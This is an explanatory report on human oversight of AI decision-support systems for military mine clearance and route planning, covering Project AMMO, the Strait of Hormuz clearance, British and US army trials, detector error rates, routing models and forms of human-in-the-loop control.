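# Human oversight of military AI that affects soldiers' risk of death: mine clearance, routing and the reach of autonomous-weapons rules

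## What is military decision support, and where does it already bear on soldiers' lives?

Military decision support is software that gives commanders and soldiers information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the use of force to them. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders want these systems because they must quickly take in a lot of information and make life-and-death decisions from it. The lives at stake may be those of the enemy, civilians near a target, or the soldiers who use the software. For example, a program that looks for mines or picks a road affects where its own side drives and walks.

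In a hypothetical case, a platoon has to cross a mined field before dawn. A small drone flies over the field and sends images to a program trained on earlier images to recognise mines. The program marks each likely mine in red on a map. One strip along a hedge has no red marks, and the program labels it clear. An engineer and the platoon leader look at the map, and thirty soldiers walk down the strip. If the program has missed a mine, one of them may step on it. In 2026, the British and US armies both tried out software that finds mines for soldiers.

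The lane-marking program fires nothing, unlike some other military software that might be used on the same field. Suppose the enemy has a gun turret on the far side that, once switched on, finds vehicles and shoots at them with no further human action. The turret is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after activation. Suppose also that an artillery officer behind the platoon uses a program that ranks enemy positions, then chooses which of them to shell. The ranking program is a decision-support system, and its mistakes mainly harm people where the shells land. The lane-marking program is also a decision-support system, but its mistakes endanger the platoon. They are also hard to notice, because a missed mine looks like empty ground on the map.

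Naval vocabulary blurs this division a little. Mine hunters use the term "automatic target recognition", which Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* defines as the ability of an algorithm or device to recognise targets, such as mines, from sensor data. The "target" here is an object on the seabed, and someone may well blow it up, but for the crew that has to sail through afterwards, the software is a source of safety information. Whether rules for autonomous weapons apply to it is a separate legal question.

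### Autonomy, and a person in or on the loop

Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a task without human action. It is best described task by task. An underwater vehicle may steer itself along a search pattern while a sailor reads every sonar picture, or a sailor may steer while software reads the pictures. Software could mistake a mine for a rock only in the second arrangement, and that error could get a ship sunk.

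"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard, not that a system is autonomous or uses AI. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) describes the Royal Navy's mine-disposal equipment for the Strait of Hormuz: a portable, remotely operated underwater vehicle called Defender, an attachment called Viper that fixes an explosive charge to a mine, and a system that fires the charge from a safe distance. The equipment takes the diver out of the water, but a human operator still controls it. Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands the squadron, said explosive disposal should "use remote means whenever possible". This principle is about distance from the blast and does not specify who, or what, decides that an object is a mine.

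A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person does something, such as approving a plan. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Decision support applies no force, so "acting" here means something milder, such as releasing a lane to the soldiers who will use it. In the invented case, the engineer is in the loop if the lane stays off the platoon's screens until she approves it. She is on the loop if the lane appears on every screen at once and she can strike it out. Researchers divide these arrangements more finely, with good reason, because the labels alone don't show how much control the person has. Somebody always decides to take the first step into the lane, so a person is in some sense always involved, but that person may have only the map to go on.

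### Four kinds of mine clearance

"Mine clearance" covers at least four jobs, which differ in how quickly they must be done and how much error they can tolerate. The quantity that distinguishes them is residual risk, the chance that a mine remains in ground or water that someone has declared clear.

Breaching means opening a lane through a minefield quickly, often under fire, and accepting some remaining risk. Speed matters because a column that stops in front of a minefield is easy to shell. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016), place breaching under "assured mobility", the ability of a force to move where and when it wants without interruption or delay, and make this the commander's responsibility. They also list avoiding an obstacle before neutralising it. A map of likely mines therefore affects the choice of route as well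 as the breach, and if the map is wrong, a unit can move into the mines it meant to avoid.

Armies would like to clear lanes through minefields without using people at all. In Defence Team News' *Clearing the way for safer military operations* (2026), the Canadian defence scientist Anthony Faust said that he and his colleagues foresee autonomous uncrewed systems replacing the crewed tanks that now do this work. They built a test minefield 200 metres long, with mines, wire, cement obstacles and anti-tank trenches. Most of the solutions they are looking at concern detection. Faust added that they still have to think about how to neutralise the mines and how to get a tank, and eventually an infantry brigade, through to fight on the other side, so soldiers would still have to cross the lane even if uncrewed systems cleared it.

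Route clearance means searching a road or track for explosive hazards and removing them so that traffic can pass. The U.S. Army's *Engineer Operations*, an older manual for brigades and smaller units, treats breaching and clearing in separate appendices. Unlike a breaching force, a clearance team can usually stop at a suspicious object. It also has reason to tolerate less remaining risk, because many vehicles will use the road and a mine that the first convoy passes safely may hit a later one. A cleared road does not stay clear for long, because the enemy can return at night and lay more mines.

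The corresponding work at sea is naval mine countermeasures, which the Joint Chiefs define broadly as all actions that keep enemy mines from altering a friendly force's plans, operations or manoeuvre. The aim in their executive summary is to reduce the threat to ships that transit selected waterways, with no percentage specified. How much reduction is enough depends on who is sailing, since a navy in a hurry may accept a risk that an insurer will not cover. In *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, Vianello and Giorguli, retired members of the Italian Navy, argue that even old mines require formal clearance and verification before navigation can safely resume. They say neutralising the mines is not enough, because shipowners, insurers and markets also need assurance that the danger has gone.

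Humanitarian demining has the strictest clearance standard and the least time pressure. It normally takes place after the fighting, on land where civilians will farm and build. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), traces how the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) have defined clearance. The older definition required the removal or destruction of all mine and explosive-remnant hazards from a specified area to a specified depth. A 2018 revision added "or other agreed parameters", since depth alone is a poor measure when, for example, a bomb is behind a door in a house. The wording that GICHD reproduces still covers "all" explosive ordnance, within whatever limits the national mine action authority or the tasking authority has set.

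This definition gives no percentage or universal depth. Those numbers belong in national standards. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* advises each country to set a minimum clearance depth and a minimum target size, and to specify what clearance teams must do to reach the desired confidence that land is free of ordnance within those limits. "All" therefore means everything above a certain size and within a certain depth, and smaller or deeper items may remain. GICHD's *Residual Risk Management* makes national authorities responsible for policies that keep this remainder at a level that authorities and stakeholders have agreed is "tolerable". *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson, 2018) found that sampling land after clearance adds little confidence that the land is free of explosive hazards. If this is right, most of the confidence has to come from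 the quality of the original search.

The same detector can thus be good enough for one of these jobs and unacceptable for another. Its performance is described by two figures. The miss rate is the share of mines it fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear places it marks as mined. A commander whose alternative is to drive tanks into an unsearched minefield may accept a detector that misses one mine in ten, but nobody should hand a field back to a farmer on that basis. If a press release about "AI mine detection" omits both figures and does not name the job, readers cannot judge whether the software is safe to rely on.

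### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the mine-recognition software on uncrewed underwater vehicles. The Navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The main publicly reported contractor is Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award of $16.5 million in April 2025. In late April 2026 the Navy added a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to a Reuters report in Military Times.

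Domino's product is roughly a platform that others use to build and repair the detectors. A vehicle collects sonar and camera data, and recognition models, which are programs trained on earlier examples, pick out objects that look like mines. The platform lets the Navy's teams see how well the models are doing in the field, find their failures, retrain them on new data and send corrected versions back to the vehicles. A Navy notice reproduced by OrangeSlices AI supports this reading. In it, the Navy proposes to buy commercial tools for running machine-learning models and engineering work to install and configure them in government cloud systems.

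Domino Data Lab promotes speed as a selling point. Military Times reports that the Navy once needed up to six months to teach its vehicles to recognise a new type of mine and that, according to Domino, this now takes days. The company's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives slightly different figures: retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and installing new models on vehicles fell from 6 months to 6 days. The company credits the gain to separating software updates from hardware maintenance. Previously, the Navy had to wait for a vehicle to resurface before it could improve what the vehicle recognised.

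There is good reason to want this because, as CSET warns, AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A new mine on an unfamiliar seabed is such a setting. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, gave Reuters the hypothetical example of vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic being redeployed to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz. He said that with his company's software, the Navy could be ready in a week rather than a year.

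These numbers come from Domino, the company that sells the platform, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment to Reuters. Serving officers offer some support, although their statements appear in Domino's own marketing. Commander Eli Ford, of the Navy office that runs the project, said that at an exercise in the autumn of 2023 the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider set of threats and returned updated models to operators. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force worked with the system, said that it could update its models while "remaining confident in their performance". It is reasonable to conclude that the update cycle works and is much faster than it was.

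The faster updates alone do not show that detection has improved, and Domino publishes neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for the project. It also does not say how much of the six days goes to testing the new model. The company describes the output as intelligence that naval decision-makers act on, but does not explain how an operator confirms or rejects a particular object on the seabed. It says the 2026 contract takes the technology beyond mine countermeasures, so the $99.7 million does not measure what the Navy is spending on finding mines.

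### The Strait of Hormuz

The contract came during a real clearance operation. After the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Iran said it had mined the strait. US Central Command announced on 11 April that two destroyers had entered the Gulf to begin establishing a safe passage, and that underwater drones would join them. In September, the Financial Times published details from people familiar with the mission.

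*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises that account. For four months, mostly at night, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed for suspicious objects with high-resolution sonar. A small team of divers could then go out in an inflatable boat, swim to an object, attach a charge and detonate it. Robotic craft could also destroy mines. In *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (World Israel News, 2026), Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, explains that a diver usually follows the search and has to "get in the water and approach the mine". *Οι νυχτερινές αποστολές των Navy SEALs για τον καθαρισμό των Στενών* (from the Greek outlet Madata.gr) adds that disposal by robot is safer for personnel but takes noticeably longer. Choosing between a diver and a robot therefore partly meant weighing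 the risk to personnel against the time needed. No US casualties have come to light.

In an operation like this one, different errors in reading the sonar image put different people at risk. If the reader mistakes a rock for a mine, a diver may go into dark water, under threat from missiles and drones, to blow it up. If a mine is mistaken for a rock, no diver is sent and a ship sails over the mine.

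Public sources do not show whether AI did any of this reading. They establish that uncrewed vehicles carried the sonar, but not whether a recognition model or a human analyst judged the objects, or what happened when the two disagreed. Outlets relaying the same Financial Times story also differ on the equipment used. HuffPost Greece's *Μυστική επιχείρηση των ΗΠΑ στον Ορμούζ* names the Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish, an underwater vehicle with mine-hunting sonar, as something the force could use, whereas Madata.gr reports that the force did use it. Kingfish's presence would not establish that a Project AMMO model was aboard. The Reuters report connects the Domino contract to the strait but says only that the software "could quicken" the work.

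AI has a clearer role in allied navies' minehunting, at least as reported. *Невидимата война в Ормузкия проток*, an article in the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg that relays BBC reporting, describes a system that the French company Thales developed with the British and French navies. An uncrewed boat tows a five-metre, torpedo-shaped sonar body that produces a three-dimensional image of the seabed, and AI picks out suspicious objects in the image. About twenty operators work in shifts on shore, replacing a minehunter's crew of around eighty. Steve Prest of RUSI, a London defence think tank, who introduced uncrewed minehunting to the Royal Navy, expects AI to analyse the data on the spot in future, so operators won't have to wait for the vehicle to return to base.

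It is hard to judge how well the mine search in the strait worked, because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines were laid, and so what share the search missed. The International Maritime Organization said in June that about 80 mines lay in the main shipping lanes, yet the only confirmed sighting in the Financial Times account came from a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Shipping executives and security advisers were confident that the southern passage near Oman was clear, but less sure of the rest. Maritime authorities have confirmed no mine strikes, though Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim that a supertanker hit two mines on 31 August. On 30 August, the Americans were still striking launchers that they said were about to fire more mines into the water.

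### The British and American army trials

On land, the evidence comes from test grounds. The British trial is the easier one to interpret, because its organisers laid the mines themselves. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, from the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes several weeks of work with 33 Engineer Regiment, a bomb-disposal and search unit, at the regiment's base in Essex. The team placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions across varied terrain. Small drones carried sensors over them and relayed the data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions. The team also showed that it could quickly retrain the models for new kinds of threat and different surroundings.

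The human role is fairly clear here, since the AI is a tool for searching the imagery and an operator sits between the drone and any decision. No one outside the programme knows how well the operator and the AI searched together. Dstl knew where every replica lay and could have published a miss rate, but its announcement of 2 April 2026 doesn't include one. It also gives no timings to support the claim that the drones let the experts work faster. Dstl is a government laboratory, not a vendor, but it led the trial and has its own interest in a success. Forces News' *British Army trials AI drones to spot explosives* reported that the Army is expected to roll the drones out. Dstl is more cautious and plans further trials during 2026 to mature the technology and guide a purchase.

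The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors, communications and intelligence systems, has automated more of the search. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes the Center's Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload, a set of sensors and software mounted on a military vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot carrier and a robot dog. An AI model detects and classifies explosive hazards and reports them in real time to a map shared by soldiers in the vehicles and staff in the command post. Lafontaine, who works in the Center's public affairs office, writes that this cuts hours of manual scanning to milliseconds.

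On this description, soldiers no longer do the scanning. They look at a map that the model has filled in and presumably decide whether to stop, go round or press on. Lafontaine does not mention anyone confirming detections before they reach the map, or examining the ground that the model left unmarked. The prototype may include these steps. If it does not, the soldiers in the second vehicle will be acting on a map that no one has checked, and the British arrangement, in which an operator works through the imagery, would be more cautious.

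The Center presents the payload as a proof of concept. Its staff demonstrated it at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in April 2026, but have yet to try it in the range of heat, humidity, sand, dust, snow, ice and soil types that soldiers meet. Given CSET's warning about unfamiliar settings, a result from Virginia in spring is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a frozen field or on a desert track. The project's technical lead also reports that the team can change the system on the same day that sergeants comment on it. This is a sensible way to build a prototype, but the system may change between a sergeant's morning trial and his afternoon one. As with the British trial, the published account includes no detection figures.

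An earlier account of the Center's work best shows how such software might affect a soldier's decision. Richardson (2025), in *The C5ISR Center uses AI, ML to transform countermine operations*, describes a Stryker, an armoured troop carrier, to which the Center had added thermal sensors and software that tags threats. A computer scientist there recommended it as an extra set of eyes for soldiers who are tired after a day or two without a break. Staff Sergeant Christopher Miller, a combat engineer assigned to the Center, said that with the cameras and the AI tags "we know what's outside before that ramp drops", referring to the ramp by which the squad leaves the vehicle. He named avoiding landmines as one benefit. Miller was speaking of his own organisation's equipment after exercises in Virginia. Public sources do not show that a squad in combat has yet left a vehicle because the software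 had found no threats.

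## How does a detection or routing error become a casualty?

Several ordinary processing steps can lead a soldier onto a missed mine. In the platoon example, a camera on the drone records the field. A recognition model picks out suspicious objects and gives each a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the object's resemblance to mines in the training images. A threshold converts the score into "mined" or "clear". Mapping software plots the results, a planner (a person or a program) draws a route between the marks, and thirty soldiers walk along it. Each step discards some information, so the platoon leader's map may not show uncertainty that was plain in the data.

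### What each step leaves out

An AI model cannot find a mine that its sensor misses, such as a buried plastic mine in a photograph that shows only grass. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint, compares nine kinds of sensor on a field that researchers had seeded with mines and other munitions. Drone photographs revealed 94.8% of the items on the surface. For buried items, handheld metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of those containing iron but under 10% of the plastic ones. Ground-penetrating radar found 55.6% of buried plastic items from a cart and only 18.2% from a drone. These rates measure the performance of the sensors, not of AI programs that analyze their data.

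The model then produces a list of objects, usually with no indication of how well it could search the ground between them, so bare soil and soil under a bush both appear blank. *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, Baur's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, offers a way to estimate from vegetation height what share of the visible ordnance a detector would find. The thesis proposes this for choosing where and when to fly, but the estimate could also be used to shade the badly searched parts of a map. RIT's *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor Sensing and Artificial Intelligence* describes related work on helping operators tell reliable detections from uncertain ones.

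The threshold discards the score itself. With a threshold of 0.5, an object that scored 0.49 and one that scored 0.02 both disappear from the map. A lower threshold catches more mines but raises more false alarms, so somebody has to choose how many extra detours to accept to avoid missing a mine. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 35 mine detectors, set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 score, which counts one missed mine as heavily as one false alarm. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but for the platoon a false alarm means a detour and a miss may mean a death. Lekhak and colleagues write that field use would need thresholds based on risk.

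Mapping adds position errors. Steckenrider, Kim and colleagues worked on this step at the US Military Academy at West Point in *From Detection to Traversal*, using orange traffic cones in place of mines to make detection easy. Their software calculates the location of each sighting from the drone's position and camera angle. It represents the sighting as a bell-shaped hill of probability, which is wider when the location is less certain. It then adds the hills together, tilts the whole surface towards the exit and plots a path that runs downhill, around the hills.

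The simulation covered 25 search missions over a 50-by-50-metre square containing 100 mines, each 32 centimetres wide, with 200 paths drawn across the square for each mission. The average closest approach to a mine ranged from 1.43 metres down to 24 centimetres, depending on the errors in camera angle and image position. With the largest angle errors, the hills on the map were so low and broad that they barely deflected the paths, which ran almost straight and passed within about 30 centimetres of a mine on average. A straight route on a screen may therefore mean either that the ground has no mines or that the map is too imprecise to route around them.

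A mine the model missed adds no hill to the surface. The formula also gives every sighting equal weight, so a mine seen in forty frames adds forty times as much as a mine seen in one. Steckenrider and colleagues suggest that users could adjust the uncertainty settings by hand to get better paths. This may well work, but the width of a hill would then no longer measure how accurately the drone located the mine.

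The route leaves out the most information, because the platoon leader gets only one line and not the slightly longer alternative that might have been much safer. The planner also selects ground with no marks on it, and a missed mine has no mark, so the planner does nothing to steer soldiers away from mines the detector missed. Thirty people then walk along the same line, and a mine that the first soldier steps over can still kill the tenth.

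### The chance that a "clear" segment holds a mine

Suppose the engineer divides the field into segments and the detector labels each of them. The chance that a segment holds a mine although the detector called it clear is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of segments that are mined, d is the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and f is the false-alarm rate. The top line is the share of all segments that are mined and missed. The bottom line adds the segments that are empty and correctly called clear.

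In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 segments are mined (p = 0.10). The detector finds 95% of the mined segments (d = 0.95) and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 empty segments (f = 0.10) and correctly marks the other 810 as clear. Of the 815 segments marked clear, 5 are mined, or about 0.6%. If a platoon has to cross 20 of these segments, the chance that at least one is mined is 1 − (1 − 5/815)^20, or about 11.6%.

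A detector that finds 95% of mines can still leave a mine in roughly one lane in nine. Without a detector, a lane of 20 segments chosen blindly would contain a mine about 88% of the time.

The result depends on how many segments the enemy has mined as well as on the detector. If 30% of the segments are mined, the same detector leaves a mine in about 38% of lanes. The calculation also treats the segments as independent, which they are not in real minefields. If the detector's misses cluster, for example under one hedge, fewer lanes will contain a missed mine, but those that do may contain several. A mine left in a segment also may not explode, because people may walk past it.

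### Why a second reader may add little

The obvious remedy is to have a person read the images too, and to open a segment only if both the person and the AI call it clear. If the person has the same 95% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate as the AI, the benefit depends almost entirely on whether the two miss the same mines.

| Invented example | Chance of a mine in a "clear" segment | Chance over 20 segments |
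|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.61% | 11.6% |
| AI and human, independent errors | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Human also misses half of the mines the AI misses | 0.34% | 6.6% |
| Human also misses every mine the AI misses | 0.68% | 12.8% |

If their errors are independent, the human catches 95% of the mines the AI missed, and nearly all the danger is removed. If the human also misses half of the AI's misses, most of this benefit is lost. In the last row, the human catches none of the AI's misses but rejects some empty segments, so the remaining "clear" ground is slightly more dangerous because mines make up a larger share of it. The human's own score is the same in every row, so testing the person and the AI separately would not show which row applies. That requires testing both on the same mines and counting the ones they both miss.

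A detector and a human reviewer will probably miss some of the same mines when both use the same images. Lekhak and colleagues show detectors missing mines in vegetation, shadow, clutter and poor contrast. These conditions also make mines harder for people to see, and a reviewer checking the same photograph cannot see a mine covered by a leaf.

People who label training images can also pass their misses on to the AI. Lekhak and colleagues rechecked a set of mine photographs that earlier researchers had labelled for training. Their corrections raised the number of training images marked as containing a mine from 5,234 to 6,272, so the original labels had treated many images with a visible mine as empty. A model trained on such labels learns to treat those mines as background. Five versions of one detector scored 60.4% on average when trained on the old labels and 87.5% when trained on the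 new ones, with both measured against the corrected labels. Part of the gap comes from badly drawn boxes rather than missed mines.

An independent check needs different information, such as from another sensor, another angle or an engineer examining the ground. Even a sensor that works on a different principle may miss the mines that matter most. A camera misses a buried plastic mine because it is buried, and a metal detector will probably miss it because it is plastic. A cart with ground-penetrating radar would help more, at 55.6%, but someone would have to get it over the ground.

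### How well drone-based detectors perform

The 95% in the example is generous for a detector on new terrain. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. The targets were replicas or inert examples of two small surface mines, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". Every detector was less accurate on the American images. YOLOv12-Small found the most mines in the Italian images, 84.7%, but only 39.7% in the American ones. RF-DETR-Large found the most in the American images, 67.5%, down from 80.5% in the Italian ones. A buyer who tested only on the Italian images would have preferred YOLOv12-Small, which missed about 60% of the mines in the American images.

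If these were the detection rates per segment in the invented example, and the false-alarm rate were still 10%, a lane that RF-DETR-Large marked as clear on the new terrain would contain a mine about 54% of the time. For YOLOv12-Small, it would be about 76%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the study counts mines in single images, while a drone may film the same mine many times and get several chances to detect it.

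A detector can raise few false alarms and still miss most of the mines. D-FINE-XLarge, another detector in the comparison, was correct for 97.8% of the objects it flagged in the American images but found only 36.1% of the mines. Soldiers who checked its red marks would find a mine nearly every time and might reasonably come to trust it, but they would not learn from those checks whether the unmarked ground was safe.

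Lekhak and colleagues cite an older experiment on the PFM-1 with a similar result. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when the researchers tested on images they had withheld completely from training.

A detector's performance also depends on the camera's height, the season and the type of mine. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) flew ordinary and thermal cameras over 21 types of inert mine lying on the surface in Kansas. They report mean average precision, a score that reflects how well a detector finds objects, avoids false alarms and places its boxes, so it isn't the percentage of mines found. The score was 61.9% for anti-tank mines and 19.2% for the smaller anti-personnel mines, which are the greater worry for a platoon on foot. Across all types, it fell from 65.1% at a height of 5 metres to 25.4% at 20 metres,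 and it was 50.8% on January afternoons compared with 29.3% at noon in May.

Their best model nevertheless has a headline score of 86.8%, although its average across the four categories of mine was 41.8%. Plastic anti-tank mines, the easiest category, made up about two-thirds of the test labels, which probably explains much of the difference. A unit should therefore ask for the model's score on the mines it expects to encounter.

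The evidence on buried mines mostly concerns sensors. The figures for radar and metal detectors come from measurements that the non-profit Demining Research Community coordinated between June 2023 and June 2024, so newer equipment may do better. Baur concluded from the same field of 143 items that a traditional handheld metal detector remained the most effective way to find buried targets. But using one puts a person on the ground, which the drone was meant to avoid.

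The public evidence is even thinner for types of mine absent from the training data. Lekhak and colleagues used the same two mines in a different country. Gasser, a consultant with long experience of demining technology, accepts in his 2024 editorial *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* that a drone with AI can find a few visible surface types more than 95% of the time. He calls it "a monumental task" to progress to near-perfect detection of buried and unknown types, including improvised ones. He also objects that machine-learning systems leave no audit trail after a serious error, so investigators may not be able to tell whether the sensor, the algorithm or the training data failed. The fast retraining in Project AMMO addresses part of the problem of unfamiliar mines, but only after somebody has recognised a new type and collected examples of it.

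### The price of a mine strike in minutes

A planner that considered only mine risk might never let anyone leave, so it has to weigh the risk against time. The simplest way is to minimise a single cost:

cost = minutes + w × expected casualties

The weight w is the number of minutes the planner will add to a route to avoid one expected casualty. Someone chose this tradeoff, possibly a programmer who needed a default value.

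If the independent human reading of the invented lane takes four minutes a segment, it takes 80 minutes in all. It lowers the chance of a mine in the lane from 11.6% to 0.7%, a reduction of 10.9 percentage points. For simplicity, each lane with a mine in it counts as one casualty. The planner will then include the second reading only if w is above 80/0.109, which is about 734 minutes, or just over twelve hours. With w at 600, it would skip the reading and send the platoon at once, and the map would look the same as if the reading had been done.

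Waiting is dangerous too, because a platoon in the open may come under shellfire. The 80-minute delay saves lives only if the risk of an equally bad event from other dangers stays below about 0.14% a minute (10.9 divided by 80), or roughly 8% an hour. The reading is probably worth the delay in a quiet sector at night, but under accurate artillery fire the delay may kill more soldiers than the reading saves.

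Correlated errors also affect this choice. If the human misses half the mines the AI misses, the same 80 minutes reduce the risk by only about 5 percentage points. The tolerable danger of waiting falls to about 0.06% a minute, and w must exceed roughly 27 hours for the reading to be worthwhile. A commander who wrongly assumes the errors are independent could keep a platoon under fire and get less than half the risk reduction he expects.

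### What published routing models count as a danger

Researchers have built many planners of this kind, which differ mainly in the dangers they take into account. In *Multi-Criteria Integer Programming Model for Route Planning in an Off-Road Combat Environment*, Betz, Herber and Niemann (2026) combine soil condition, which affects whether a vehicle gets stuck, and the risk of enemy engagement into a single score, then search for the route with the lowest total.

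*Solving the Constrained Random Disambiguation Path Problem via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Zhou and Ceyhan, 2025) models a problem closer to the platoon's. A traveller crosses a field of suspected obstacles, each with a probability π of being real, and can check an obstacle on reaching it, within a limited budget for checks. One version of the planner adds a penalty of −α·log(1 − π) to the length of the route for each suspected obstacle. The penalty uses a logarithm because the chances of getting past several independent obstacles multiply, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, which ordinary shortest-path methods can handle.

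The number α plays the same role as w, but in units of distance. Zhou and Ceyhan set it by hand to 15 or 30. An obstacle with an even chance of being real then carries a penalty of about 10 or 21 units, in a simulated field where start and finish are 49 units apart. No value of α was best in every setting, though 15 often gave a good balance, and higher values helped where real obstacles were dense. Planning the checks in advance also lowered the expected cost. In a small example with six suspected obstacles, it was 22.0 for their method and 28.2 for a method that ignored the budget when choosing its route.

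This model covers the delay caused by false alarms but not the deaths caused by missed mines. Its traveller never crosses an unchecked obstacle, every check is correct, and every real obstacle is already on the list of suspects. *Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations* (2012) uses a similar set-up with COBRA, a US Navy minefield data set. It places 12 mines among the data set's 27 harmless objects in 19 arrangements and finds that the arrangement significantly affects how far the traveller has to go. An enemy can therefore cause more delay with the same number of mines by placing them better.

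Mines laid in patterns also undermine the assumption that suspected obstacles are independent. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (Zhou and Ceyhan, 2025) replaces it with a later model in which nearby obstacles tend to have the same status. A check that reveals a real mine therefore raises the estimated danger of its neighbours, including those beyond the sensor's range. The paper proves that, within the model, a planner that uses this correlation has an expected cost no higher than one that ignores it. For the platoon, finding one mine at the edge of the "clear" strip should lower confidence in the rest of the strip, but a map that deletes or adds one mark at a time does not make this adjustment.

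### Roads and sea lanes

On roads, the danger changes after the search. *Network routing in a dynamic environment* (2011) treats the choice of route under the threat of roadside bombs as a problem in decision theory, and illustrates it with part of a real supply network in Iraq. The paper omits the rest of the network for security reasons, and the network's full record of bombs was not available for the analysis. Estimates of p for a real road are likely to rest on similarly incomplete data.

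*Optimization-based routing and scheduling of IED-detection assets in contemporary military operations* (2009), an MIT thesis, instead plans the movements of the clearance teams. Its experiments confirm that knowing the convoys' schedules helps in planning clearance. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a road holds two bombs on average and the enemy lays another every ten hours. A team that finds 90% of the bombs and finishes five hours before the convoy leaves an average of 0.7 on the road: 0.2 that it missed and 0.5 laid after it finished. A team that finds only 80% but finishes one hour before the convoy leaves an average of 0.5. The second team makes the convoy safer, but a planner that compared only detection rates would send the first.

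A navy can measure the danger left after mine clearance at sea by the percentage of mines removed or by the chance that a mine damages the next ship. The percentage is a natural measure of the clearance force's work, but the ship's crew is more concerned with the chance of damage. In another invented example, a force removes 90% of the mines in a channel, and each remaining mine has a 20% chance of damaging a passing ship. If the enemy laid 10 mines, one remains and the next ship runs a 20% risk. If the enemy laid 50, five remain and the risk is about 67%, although the percentage cleared is the same. To convert one measure into the other, a navy needs an estimate of how many mines there were to begin with. Nobody outside Iran knew that number for the Strait of Hormuz.

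## What forms can human oversight take, and how do they compare in simulated minefields?

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify much of what an engineer does when she checks an AI's reading of a minefield. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), researchers at George Washington University, noted in a talk that "human in the loop" covers a broad set of arrangements. They set out to distinguish these arrangements in *Preposition Salad* (2025) and published a journal version, *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, later that year. Their simulations suggest that the arrangement affects how long a crossing takes and how many mines are encountered, even with the same detector.

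### Eleven arrangements at one fork

The classification distinguishes eleven arrangements by who must act to complete the task, who takes the initiative, and whether the second party can take the controls or only inform and warn. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, groups them into three families. In oversight, one party watches the other and chooses when to step in. In delegation, the party doing the work chooses when to call on the other. In teaming, both must act.

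Suppose a mine-clearing robot vehicle is leading the platoon and comes to a fork. The left track goes through a wood and takes 20 minutes, while the right one crosses grass and takes 28. A drone has filmed both, and the AI labels both clear, with 65% confidence for the wood and 75% for the grass. The AI ranks the wood first because that route is quicker.

If the engineer is an approver, the AI proposes the wood and the vehicle waits until she agrees. If she is a selector, the AI shows her both tracks and waits until she picks one. Both roles put a human in the loop, but the approver sees only the AI's first choice and may never consider the grass.

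With a veto, the AI announces a route through the wood, and the vehicle sets off unless the engineer objects in time. If she is busy on the radio, the platoon goes through the wood. A supervisor can also stop the vehicle after it has started. The engineer is "on the loop" whether she holds a veto or supervises. A policy that "a human must have authority over the route" would allow both approval and a veto, although if she stays silent, the vehicle waits under approval and sets off under a veto.

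Under executive command, she tells the AI to be cautious or bold, and it chooses the track. On the cautious setting, it takes the grass. In another form of oversight, she has no role until the crossing is over. Her feedback then comes too late to help this platoon, but it may help the next one.

The AI can also oversee the engineer. She reads the pictures and calls the wood clear while the AI checks the same pictures in the background. In one version it overrides her if it is much more confident than she is, and in a milder version it only warns her.

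With delegation, either the AI or the engineer can hand part of the task to the other. The AI might have a rule to refer every reading below 70% confidence to the engineer, so it would send her the wood and deal with the grass itself. Or it might ask her only for information, such as whether a dark patch is a ditch, and still make the decision. The engineer might hand the wood to the AI because she can't make out the ground under the trees, or use the AI only to collect more pictures.

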